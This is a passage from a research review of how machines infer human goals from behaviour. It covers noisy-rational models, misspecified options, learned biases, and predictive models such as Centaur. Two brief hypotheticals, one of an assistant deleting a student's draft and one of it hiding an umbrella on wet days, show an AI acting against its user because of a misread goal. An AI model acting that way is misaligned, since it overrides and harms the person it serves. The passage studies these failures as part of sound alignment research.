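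The richer model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a machine still did better than the noisy-rational machine when it assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness. For example, it might assume that a person heavily discounted the future when the person actually stopped planning after a few steps. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' simulations, in which the error grew gradually with the strength of a single bias. But the noisy-rational machine sometimes did worse than making no inference at all, so beating it doesn't prove that an approximate model of a bias is worth using.

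A β of 10 also implies a very reliable person. If one action is worth 1 unit more than another, the person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 tries. Chan and colleagues used only this value in the comparison, so their results don't show how much of the harm comes from leaving out the bias and how much comes from trusting the person too much.

### How much of the harm comes from confidence

One of their maps allows a rough separation. It has a reward at the top and another at the bottom, each worth a whole number of units from 0 to 4, so there are 25 candidates. Suppose that the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one is worth 1, but the person plans only four steps ahead and can't see as far as the top. They go to the bottom every time. If each trip is treated as a single choice between the two rewards, ignoring slips and discounting, the log losses are:

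| Machine's assumption | After 1 trip | After 10 trips | After 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted person (correct) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| No inference | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Noisy-rational, β = 0.1 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 34 |
| Noisy-rational, β = 1 | 5.6 | 32 | 303 |
| Noisy-rational, β = 10 | 33 | 302 | 3,002 |

After one trip, nearly all the harm comes from the crude model's confidence, which β sets. The correct model gains only 0.2 over no inference, because the trip rules out only a bottom reward of zero. The crude model loses 29 at β = 10 but only 0.2 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the trip becomes equally likely under every candidate reward, so the machine's beliefs return to its prior.

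The protection wears off as the machine sees more trips. For n choices between two options whose rewards differ by at most D units, a single choice can't change the odds between two candidate rewards by more than a factor of exp(βD). The machine's log loss therefore can't exceed the prior's by more than

n × β × D

and for longer lists of options the limit is at most twice as high. Reducing β by a factor of ten allows ten times as many choices before the limit reaches the same level. To hold the limit fixed, a designer would have to lower β in proportion to the number of choices, but then a hundred choices would count for no more than one.

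Every trip biases the machine's inference in the same direction, so lowering β to assume more noise only delays the error. If the person's errors were random, more trips would correct the inference, even with β set too low.

### Fitting the noise level to the person

Designers can also measure β by telling a person which reward to pursue, then finding the β that best explains what they do, as Ghosal and colleagues did. The short-sighted person on the map would get a low β from this test, because they go to the bottom whether or not the top is better. Fitting β to the trips themselves wouldn't work, because someone who always goes to the bottom looks like a very reliable person who likes the bottom reward.

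The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues use a 10-by-10 grid with four colours of tile. There are 1,000 candidate rewards, each depending on the colours. A calibration stage uses four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. The machine then infers an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. Regret measures how much worse the machine performs than it would if it were given the true reward. It is 0 if the machine does equally well and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

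With noisy-rational people, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. The default of β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that. When they were more reliable, using the default hardly changed regret but increased the squared error in the reward. This is probably because giving evidence too little weight keeps the estimate close to the average of all the candidates, so it favours the right colours but too weakly.

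Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe with people who never make mistakes. The proof relies on the true reward always being among the most likely ones for such people, which isn't true in general. If A could be better than B by either 2 or 5 units, each choice of A makes 5 look more likely at any β above zero, even if the truth is 2. The machine would still correctly pick A over B, so the error does little harm unless the machine has to weigh A against something else.

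The fitted β also reduced regret for some biases that it doesn't describe, namely short-sightedness and judging an experience by its most intense moment. When simulated people had both biases, fitting β lowered average regret from 0.37 with the default to 0.11, most of the way to the 0.05 achieved by a machine that knew the biases exactly. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the simulations can't show whether the exact model was really better than the fitted β.

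For short-sighted people, Ghosal and colleagues got better results when they lowered the default to 0.5 and worse results when they raised it to 5. This supports the view that overconfidence caused much of the harm.

For optimism, by contrast, the fitted β did no better than the default, and regret rose as people became more optimistic or pessimistic. The best β for an optimistic person varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value measured on the calibration rewards didn't carry over. At extreme levels of optimism, the machine also couldn't tell the candidate rewards apart, because they all explained the behaviour about equally badly. It had the same problem with very short-sighted people, whose behaviour every candidate explained about equally well. Neither a good fit nor a stable β therefore guaranteed a good inference.

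The type of feedback matters too. When people compared two finished routes, false beliefs about where a step might lead made no difference, because the comparison didn't require them to predict anything. Fitting β helped when short-sighted people compared routes, but gave only a slight and statistically insignificant improvement when they chose where to stop a robot.

β can also affect which questions a robot asks. Demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback from reliable people, but comparisons were more informative from noisy ones. A noisy person who can choose among many routes often takes one that says little about the reward, whereas the robot can choose two routes that make a comparison informative. A robot that knows someone demonstrates badly but compares well can therefore ask for comparisons.

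A small study with seven people supports these results. The participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Demonstrating was hard because the game ran at six steps per second and the player kept sliding unless they pressed a key. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β did better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose which feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes.

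The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. Outside a laboratory, it may also be hard to give someone a reward to pursue, and their noise level may differ between pursuing an assigned reward and pursuing their own. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating all behaviour as noisy-rational where safety is critical, and recommend more work on detailed models of bias.

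### Extra noise when the machine chooses the questions

Choosing informative questions can backfire if the machine has the wrong model of the person. The simulations in Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, involve people who accept or refuse gambles. A gamble pays G with probability p and otherwise loses L. The machine assumes that its value is

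p · G^α − (1 − p) · L^α

and that people accept it with a probability that follows the noisy-rational formula. It has to learn α. The simulated people actually follow prospect theory, so they distort the probabilities and feel losses up to twice as strongly.

When the simulated people behaved as the machine assumed, it learned faster by choosing the most informative question each time than by asking at random. When they followed prospect theory, the chosen questions led to worse predictions across the full set of 200 gambles. The machine asked mainly about gambles that were informative according to its wrong model, and a wrong model's best fit depends on which choices it is fitted to, as in the film example.

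This damage was smaller when the machine assumed that people were ten times less sensitive to value than they really were, which is like dividing β by ten. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues used a simpler problem in which the machine fits a straight line to data from a curve. Assuming more noise could help by leading the machine to ask better questions or by making its predictions less exact. They kept the questions chosen under the low noise assumption and raised only the noise level used for learning. The damage fell almost as much as it did when the questions changed too, so the less exact predictions explain nearly all of the benefit.

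But the extra noise makes good models worse. Sloman and colleagues measure how wrong a model is by the divergence between the truth and the model's best fit. When they raised the assumed standard deviation from the correct 100 to 1,000, the largest divergence in their simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85. For normally distributed noise, however, a standard deviation ten times too high adds a divergence of 1.81 even if the model is otherwise perfect. By this measure, the extra noise helps only if the original divergence was above about 1.83. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that it also reduces how much the machine can learn from limited data, and they recommend first testing whether the model is wrong.

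### Wrong assumptions about the person's options

A simple model can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* tests this on four grids containing lava and a goal worth 2 units. Simulated people choose the best route open to them, while the robot assumes they had a different set of routes. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so it is negative if the mistake helps.

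| Robot's assumed options | Could the person take the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of them, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of them, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of them, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of them, plus others | No | 2.06 |

The mistakes were nearly harmless when the person could take the best route. The paper proves why the first two results are exact opposites. When a short list and a long list both include the best route, the person picks that route from either one. If the person has the long list and the robot assumes the short one, the robot may lose some reward, and it gains exactly that amount if the lists are swapped. The average is zero if both mistakes are equally likely, but a designer who always errs in the same direction can't count on this.

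The large regret in the last row depends heavily on a few cases. Each row is an average over 24 cases, and one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the last row's total. The median regret was zero in every row, so the failures were rare but severe.

In one such failure, the person dislikes both lava and long routes, but has only two routes to choose from, both poor. They take the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the rejected route and wrongly believes the person could have taken several others, all shorter and with less lava. It therefore infers that the person likes both lava and long routes. If the robot also knows about the rejected route, it correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but still thinks they like long routes.

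The paper suggests assuming too many options rather than too few. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) recommends the reverse. It considers someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick and wants it to carry a cup of coffee upright, but can't avoid spilling at least three-quarters of the coffee. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want to keep the coffee or to spill it, and each quarter of a cup counts for 1 unit. The person keeps a quarter of the cup.

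| Share of the coffee the robot thinks the person could have kept | Belief that they want to keep it, β = 1 | Belief, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% or 25% (correct) | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0%, 25% or 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% | 0.005% |
| 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 5% | 0.00003% |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that when people always choose the best option they have, a robot that assumes they have too few options at worst keeps its prior, while one that assumes too many may become almost certain of the wrong reward. A low β reduces the harm from the wrong list of options but doesn't reverse the wrong conclusion.

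The choice between the two recommendations depends on whether the person could have done the best thing. If they could, extra options on the robot's list do little harm on average, but if a disability or an awkward joystick prevented them, a short list is safer. Jonnavittula and Losey build the short list from the person's own demonstrations, adding noisier or simpler variations. They don't expect people to reveal all their options without help. For example, someone with two possible demonstrations and β = 5 has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one at least once in 50 tries.

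One case from the lava grids shows that the robot's confidence doesn't explain all the harm. The simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, so they take a long one through lava. The robot thinks they also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. This mistake makes the robot less certain about the reward than it would be if it knew which routes the person considered. It still loses 0.67 units, a third of what the goal is worth, because its beliefs are spread around the wrong reward.

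### A single misread demonstration

Recent methods combine several kinds of feedback, so a wrong noise level for one kind may affect what the machine learns from all the others. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated feedback on small grids. The machine learns from one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 signals about when to stop. It assumes β = 10 for the demonstration, when the true value is 0.1, and β = 5 for the comparisons, when the true value is 0.01. In the table, a machine trained on the true reward scores 100 and random behaviour scores 0.

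| Feedback used | Feedback with the wrong noise level | Score, map with one distant reward | Score, map with a cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration only | None | 95 | 80 |
| Demonstration only | Demonstration | 10 | 15 |
| All four kinds | None | 100 | 100 |
| All four kinds | Comparisons | 90 | 90 |
| All four kinds | Demonstration | 50 | 38 |
| All four kinds | All four | 50 | 43 |

The other feedback compensated for the bad comparisons but not for the bad demonstration. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points, so the differences between the last two rows are not meaningful. On a third map, which had a trap, the bad demonstration lowered the combined score from 95 to 73.

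These tests change the data as well as the accuracy of the model, because a demonstration with β = 0.1 is close to random wandering and would teach little even if the machine used the correct β. This probably explains much of the fall when the machine had only the demonstration. It can't explain the fall with all four kinds of feedback, because any two of the other kinds, with no demonstration, scored at least 70 on both maps in the same experiments. The misread demonstration did more harm than having none, because at β = 10 the machine treated nearly random steps as strong evidence, which outweighed hundreds of other signals.

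Baur and colleagues tested only machines that assumed people were more reliable than they were. They mention that the machine could estimate the noise levels together with the reward. That would help if the other feedback showed that the demonstration was unreliable, but feedback with the same bias would appear to confirm the demonstration.

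## Learning human biases from data instead of assuming them

A designer who doesn't know which biases an overseer has may correct for the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that assumes short-sightedness may conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and might delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again. The machine could instead learn from data how people turn their goals into behaviour.

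### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

A machine that learns the human model as well as the reward can explain the same behavior with many different rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that if the human model can take any form, every reward is consistent with everything a person does. The proof is that, for any reward, there is a human model in which people ignore their reward and behave exactly as that person does. More observation can't help, because the result assumes that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation.

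Suppose that someone takes an umbrella when the forecast is for rain and leaves it at home otherwise. Each of these explanations predicts exactly that:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly | To stay dry without carrying things needlessly |
| By a fixed habit that ignores what they want | Nothing at all |
| By taking the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what they do (1 point for each such action, 0 for any other) |
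| By taking the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing exactly what they do (−1 point for each such action, 0 for any other) |
| By always doing what serves them worst | To get wet, and to carry things needlessly |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations degenerate. The last row is more worrying, because a perfect maximiser of one reward behaves just like a perfect minimiser of its opposite. A machine that settled on that explanation would hide the umbrella on wet days.

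The machine can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the human's behaviour. If options A and B can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, choosing either one risks losing 2 units compared with choosing the other, and flipping a coin still risks losing 1 unit on average.

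The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described the same difficulty three years earlier in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considered even this version wide open. A more accurate human model always helps with forecasting, but a perfect forecast only allows the machine to do what the person would have done. To do better than the person, the machine has to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, which is why Christiano called the error model "the main affair".

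Christiano accepts that a crude error model can work in a narrow task where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for running a company or designing a city. He also suggests that a richer model may be hard to build, because describing all the ways people depart from rationality may be no easier than describing their behaviour in full.

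### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data, statisticians often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward and the human model. Such a program needs very little extra code to reproduce the behaviour, because it only has to apply the human model to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The degenerate explanations come close to this minimum because each consists of the program for the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "give 1 point for whatever this program would do". Reversing both the true reward and the true human model adds little more than two minus signs to the true explanation.

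They also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is much longer than the shortest possible one, because it has to include facts about people's mistakes that can't be determined from their behaviour. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true explanation has to include the size of the mistake in each case. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

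The proof by itself is weaker than it looks, because it treats two explanations as equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some small constant. A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of only 20 bits makes the shorter one about a million times as likely. If people were rational apart from a few biases, the true explanation might be the shortest program for their behaviour, and a simplicity prior could find it. Designers couldn't rely on this, however, because using a different programming language could easily change the lengths by more than 20 bits.

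An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the degenerate explanations. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't either, because no reward is simpler than wanting nothing. Limiting the complexity of the human model alone also fails, because taking the best immediate action is a very simple rule. Requiring the reward and the human model to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but other degenerate explanations could divide the complexity more evenly. The opposite reward would also remain possible, because reversing both the reward and the human model hardly changes the complexity of either.

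The appendix suggests using the way a person reaches a decision as another source of evidence. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to stay in. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because of his confidence. Either motive would lead her to stay in, but through a different calculation.

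A machine that could inspect Alice's reasoning might tell them apart if it knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. Researchers can't read a person's reasoning directly, but they have partial evidence of it. For instance, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites work that models attention from gaze and reaction times.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

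Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Shah and colleagues try three assumptions:

- The person plans in the same way across similar tasks.
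- The machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.
- The person is close to rational.

Assuming that a person plans the same way in every task isn't enough to infer what they want, since they could be doing what serves them worst every time. The assumption becomes useful once the machine knows some of the rewards. If an employer pays the person with the umbrella to deliver a parcel dry, and they take the umbrella, this shows that they don't do what serves them worst. It also shows that they look beyond immediate rewards, because picking up an umbrella helps only later. If another employer pays them to test a raincoat in the rain, and they leave the umbrella behind, they aren't following a fixed habit either.

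All of this helps only if the person plans the same way when nobody is paying them. Shah and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, because people have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning a person's errors also assume that the person's behaviour stays fixed over time, whereas someone who is still learning a task will make different mistakes later.

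Assuming that people are nearly rational rules out the explanation that a person always does what serves them worst, but not the explanation that they want to do exactly what they do, since that would make them perfectly rational. Under the second explanation, everyone who smokes every day wants to smoke. Shah and colleagues' experiment avoids the purest form of this problem by attaching rewards only to places, so the candidate rewards don't include one for performing a particular action.

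### Learning to plan like the person

The experiment uses 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carry a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes slip sideways. There are twelve simulated demonstrators, starting with six who make no random errors:

- One plans optimally.
- Two are hyperbolic discounters, one of whom foresees temptation and avoids it.
- One plans only a few steps ahead.
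- One is overconfident and underestimates the risk of slipping.
- One is underconfident and overestimates it.

The other six plan in the same ways but choose their moves by the noisy-rational formula.

The human model is a neural network, called a neural planner here, whose layers imitate ten rounds of the Bellman calculation. It takes a map and a reward and returns the probability of each move from each square. Shah and colleagues gave it 8,000 demonstrations from each person, and inferred rewards in two stages:

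1. They trained the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, until it behaved like the person.
2. They froze the planner and adjusted the reward for each of the other 1,000 grids until the planner's moves matched the person's.

Each demonstration showed what the person would do from every square of one grid, which is more data than any real overseer would provide.

A second method used no known rewards. Shah and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate an optimal planner on 7,000 simulated grids, which built in the assumption that the person is nearly rational. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

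For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisy-rational person and used that model for everyone. They also tried an exact planner, which does the Bellman calculation directly and assumes that people are rational. The scores below are the reward a machine obtains by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the most it could get. The first two columns average Shah and colleagues' results for the six people in each group.

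| Human model | People without noise | Noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Neural, learned from a near-rational start | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Neural, assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Neural, assumes optimality | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Exact, assumes rationality | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

Both ways of learning the human model did better on average than both fixed assumptions. But the whole advantage of learning over using the same network and assuming optimality came from noisy people. For people without noise, learning did no better, even though five of those six people had a systematic bias.

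The comparison with noisy rationality is a better test of whether learning systematic biases helps, at least for the noisy people, because that model already allows for their randomness. Learning from known rewards gained about 8 points over noisy rationality, nearly all of it from the two hyperbolic discounters. The learned planner scored 98.5% and 98.8% for them, against 77.3% and 74.5% for the noisy-rational one. For noisy, overconfident people, the noisy-rational assumption did better, with 84.1% against 79.2%.

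The near-rational starting point was essential when no rewards were known. Without it, the average score was 2.6% when Shah and colleagues trained the planner and rewards together, and −3.9% when they trained them in alternation. A negative score means the machine sought out harmful squares. We would expect this failure from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, since the machine was free to combine a wrong reward with a wrong human model.

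### What the neural planner costs

Shah and colleagues say in their abstract that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural one "dwarfs" the benefit of learning people's biases, which is too strong a word for their figures. Their evidence for the loss comes from the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%, a difference of 11.2 points. Across all twelve people, learning biases gained an average of 9.8 points over assuming noisy rationality and 22.5 over assuming optimality. The loss is therefore about the size of the smaller gain and half the size of the larger one.

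The full results in the paper's appendix also show that the claim depends on who is demonstrating. The exact planner beat the learned one by 5 to 15 points on all six people without noise. With the noisy-rational person, however, the exact planner scored 8.7% and the learned planner 91.4%. Averaged over all twelve people, the exact planner scored 17.6 points lower.

Ignoring systematic bias therefore did little harm in this experiment, but ignoring noise often did a great deal. The exact planner scored at least 96% with four of the five people who were biased but not noisy, and 87.5% with the fifth, who was short-sighted. Noise can't fully explain the planner's failures, though, because the planner still scored 92.1% with the noisy, underconfident person and 83.4% with the noisy, short-sighted one.

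The experiment did not include an exact planner that assumes noisy rationality. Such a planner would have modeled the noisily rational person correctly and the others approximately, without the errors of a neural network. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the experiment whether learning a bias would work better than the standard crude model when the machine can calculate that model exactly.

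Crude models look much better in these results than in those of Chan and colleagues, who found that assuming noisy rationality could be worse than making no inference. But Chan and colleagues measured log loss over the whole reward, while Shah and colleagues measured how much reward the machine obtained on the same grid. Shah and colleagues suggest that a machine can do well on their task just by identifying the best square and staying there. A biased person still reveals where that square is if they eventually reach it.

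Suppose that three squares are worth 5, 3 and −2, and the machine infers 5, 0 and 0. Shah and colleagues' measure does not detect this error, because the machine still goes to the first square and obtains the full reward. But if a wall later blocks that square, the machine has no reason to prefer the square worth 3 to the one worth −2.

### The best predictor earned almost nothing

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and tested how well each method predicted what the person would do. Predictive and inferential accuracy came apart completely. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

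| Human model | Moves predicted correctly | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, assumes rationality | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Neural, learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Neural, no near-rational start, trained in alternation with the rewards | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Neural, no near-rational start, trained together with the rewards | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The exact planner's poor predictions are partly an artefact. Several moves are often equally good, and a planner that breaks ties differently from the demonstrator loses accuracy even if it has the right goal. The more telling comparison is between the two neural planners that predicted 62% and 63% of moves. They forecast the person about equally well, but one had learned what the person wanted and the other hadn't. A designer who tested only the forecasts would have had no reason to choose between them. (The appendix reports exactly 2.6%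 for all twelve demonstrators when training the planner and rewards together without the near-rational start. This looks odd and may be an error, but the alternating method failed with all twelve too.)

### Large models of human choice

Since 2019, researchers have collected much more data on human decisions and used it to build models that predict those decisions much better. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports people's choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. The researchers trained neural networks with different amounts of psychological theory built in, and measured how often each one predicted the more popular gamble in problems it hadn't seen.

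| What the network may learn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| How people value each payoff | 81.4% |
| The same, plus how they distort probabilities | 82.3% |
| A mixture of two ways to value payoffs and two ways to distort probabilities | 84.2% |
| Anything at all about the two gambles | 84.8% |

The results follow the bias-variance pattern. Psychologists' theories predicted choices better than the flexible networks when data was as scarce as in earlier studies, but worse with the full data set. Bourgin and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, had already argued that because human choices are noisy, predicting them requires either enormous samples or a network that starts from psychological theory. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, however, describes a competition in which fairly generic machine learning beat psychological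 theories after training on only 210 pairs of gambles.

The most accurate network is of little direct use for reward inference because it takes in both gambles and returns the probability of each choice, without giving either gamble its own value. Peterson and colleagues found that letting one gamble affect how people see the other improved predictions more than any other change. If a gamble's worth really depends on the other gamble on offer, there may be no fixed reward to recover.

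The mixture model contains two sets of values. In one, gains and losses count equally, and in the other, losses count for more. Suppose someone turns down a coin flip that would win them $150 or lose them $100. If losses feel twice as bad to them, the flip is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25, so the model predicts the refusal. An assistant that treats loss aversion as a mistake would accept the bet on their behalf and win $25 on average, while one that treats it as part of what they want would refuse. Both assistants can use the same forecasting model, and more data on choices can't show which of them is right.

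Centaur extends this approach to much more of psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. When Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen, its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. This is like giving the actual choice a probability of 64% instead of 57%. Centaur predicted better in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. After training that included tasks with two slot machines, it also adapted better to a similar task with three, with a log loss of 0.42 compared with 0.98 for the specialised model.

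Christiano predicted that ordinary progress in AI would probably make machines fairly good at predicting what people will do, without showing which of those actions are mistakes. Centaur fits that prediction so far. Binz and colleagues test whether it predicts people's choices, whether it behaves like people when it plays through an experiment, and whether its internal activity resembles brain activity. They don't test whether it can infer a person's goal when the goal isn't given. In their sample experiments, the instructions often state the goal, such as winning as many points as possible from the slot machines. Peterson and colleagues test only predictions.

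Critics of Centaur mostly object that its good predictions don't show that it thinks as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching human behaviour is evidence of matching human mechanisms. Reward inference needs the model to be right about how behaviour would change if the person wanted something else, which doesn't strictly require the mechanisms to match.

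Designers could try to use Centaur in this way by writing several versions of the instructions, each with a different goal, using Centaur to compute how probable the person's choices are under each version, and applying Bayes' rule. But if everyone in an experiment has the same goal, a model can forecast their choices perfectly without learning how the goal affects those choices. The same is true of the human model in which people act from fixed habit. A fair test would give different people different goals in the same task and check whether the model can be used to infer each person's goal from their choices.

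Newer models have mostly used a wider range of data. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Be.FM, Socrates and HumanLLM add the behavioural-science literature, large social surveys and social media, and aim to predict what individuals or whole populations will do. GeCCo may be more useful for inferring goals. It uses a language model to write psychological theories as short computer programs, whose predictions matched or beat Centaur's. People can read these programs and decide which parts describe a goal and which describe a mistake, though they still can't determine this from the data alone.

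The largest systems that infer rewards use a flexible reward model and a simpler model of the human. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey work in economics and machine learning and find that both fields usually assume people maximise their expected reward, with some randomness in their observed choices. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Route choice is similar to Christiano's example of a narrow task in which a crude error model is good enough.

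Economists also use the rationality assumption to judge whether people would be better off under a new policy, which a forecast of behaviour can't show. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show the effect of a cut, so the researchers inferred drivers' preferences from the cars they bought and sold. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. If drivers systematically underestimate running costs, the estimated benefit to them could be wrong even if the model forecasts their purchases well.

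## Experiments with human demonstrators

Real people are a harder test of a human model than simulated people, who have only the biases that their programmers gave them. This holds if the experimenters assign the reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did, so that they know what the machine should infer.

### Doing a task and teaching it

In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first appeared in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people recruited online to move a dot across a small grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. After practising, participants completed one round for each reward function, in which they learned which colours were safe and then crossed the grid.

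Half of the demonstrators earned points only for their own route, at 2 cents a point. The other half earned points the same way, but knew that another person would watch the route without seeing the points and then use what they learned on a different grid. The demonstrator would receive that person's points as a bonus. The analysis excluded two people with missing data, leaving 29 in each group and 464 demonstrations.

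People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those trying to teach wandered over several safe colours and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. When someone has a job to finish, teaching usually hurts their performance more than it did here.

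### Two robots, one set of demonstrations

Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to a literal and a pedagogic robot. Each robot starts with even odds on the eight rewards, updates its beliefs after every step and finally guesses the most probable reward. The literal robot assumes that people follow the noisy-rational model. The pedagogic robot assumes that people care about their points and also about informing a literal robot, so that each step is worth

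points for the step + κ × (rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward)

where κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. From most to least accurate, the results were:

1. The literal robot with would-be teachers
2. The pedagogic robot with would-be teachers
3. The literal robot with people just doing the task
4. The pedagogic robot with people just doing the task

The pedagogic robot, which reads behaviour as teaching, did significantly worse with people behaving ordinarily than the literal robot, which reads behaviour as ordinary, did with people trying to teach. When people were trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though not significantly. This is the surprising result for a designer, who can choose only the robot, because the ranking theorem says the pedagogic robot should do at least as well with teachers. In simulations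 with people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, it did better.

The literal robot's slight lead may be due to chance. The pedagogic robot's lack of any advantage still needs explaining, especially since its model predicted the would-be teachers' behaviour better than the literal model did.

### Teachers who don't teach as expected

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach weren't really teaching, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. The other 30%, about nine people, looked more like people who were just doing the task. With so few participants, the 70% is uncertain by about 16 points either way.

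Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, found similar variation when they fitted models to the same people. They measured how much better a model explained each person's steps when it allowed for teaching. On their scale, an improvement of at least 7.8 is significant for one person. The people trying to teach averaged 13.5 with a standard deviation of 8.8, so some of them probably scored below 7.8.

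To see whether this variation could explain the result, Milli and Dragan simulated would-be teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time and were otherwise literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two kinds of behaviour at every step:

P(step) = α × P(step if teaching) + (1 − α) × P(step if literal)

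A single α of 0.5 fitted the would-be teachers best. The pedagogic robot was still 97% accurate when every simulated person had that value, but its accuracy fell to 90% when each had the α that best fitted one of the real participants. So differences between people reduced the robot's accuracy more than a mixture of motives within each person did.

This is only a partial explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one, and with real teachers it didn't. Milli and Dragan then gave the pedagogic robot the mixture model. This model predicted the behavior of people who were trying to teach far better than either pure model did, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

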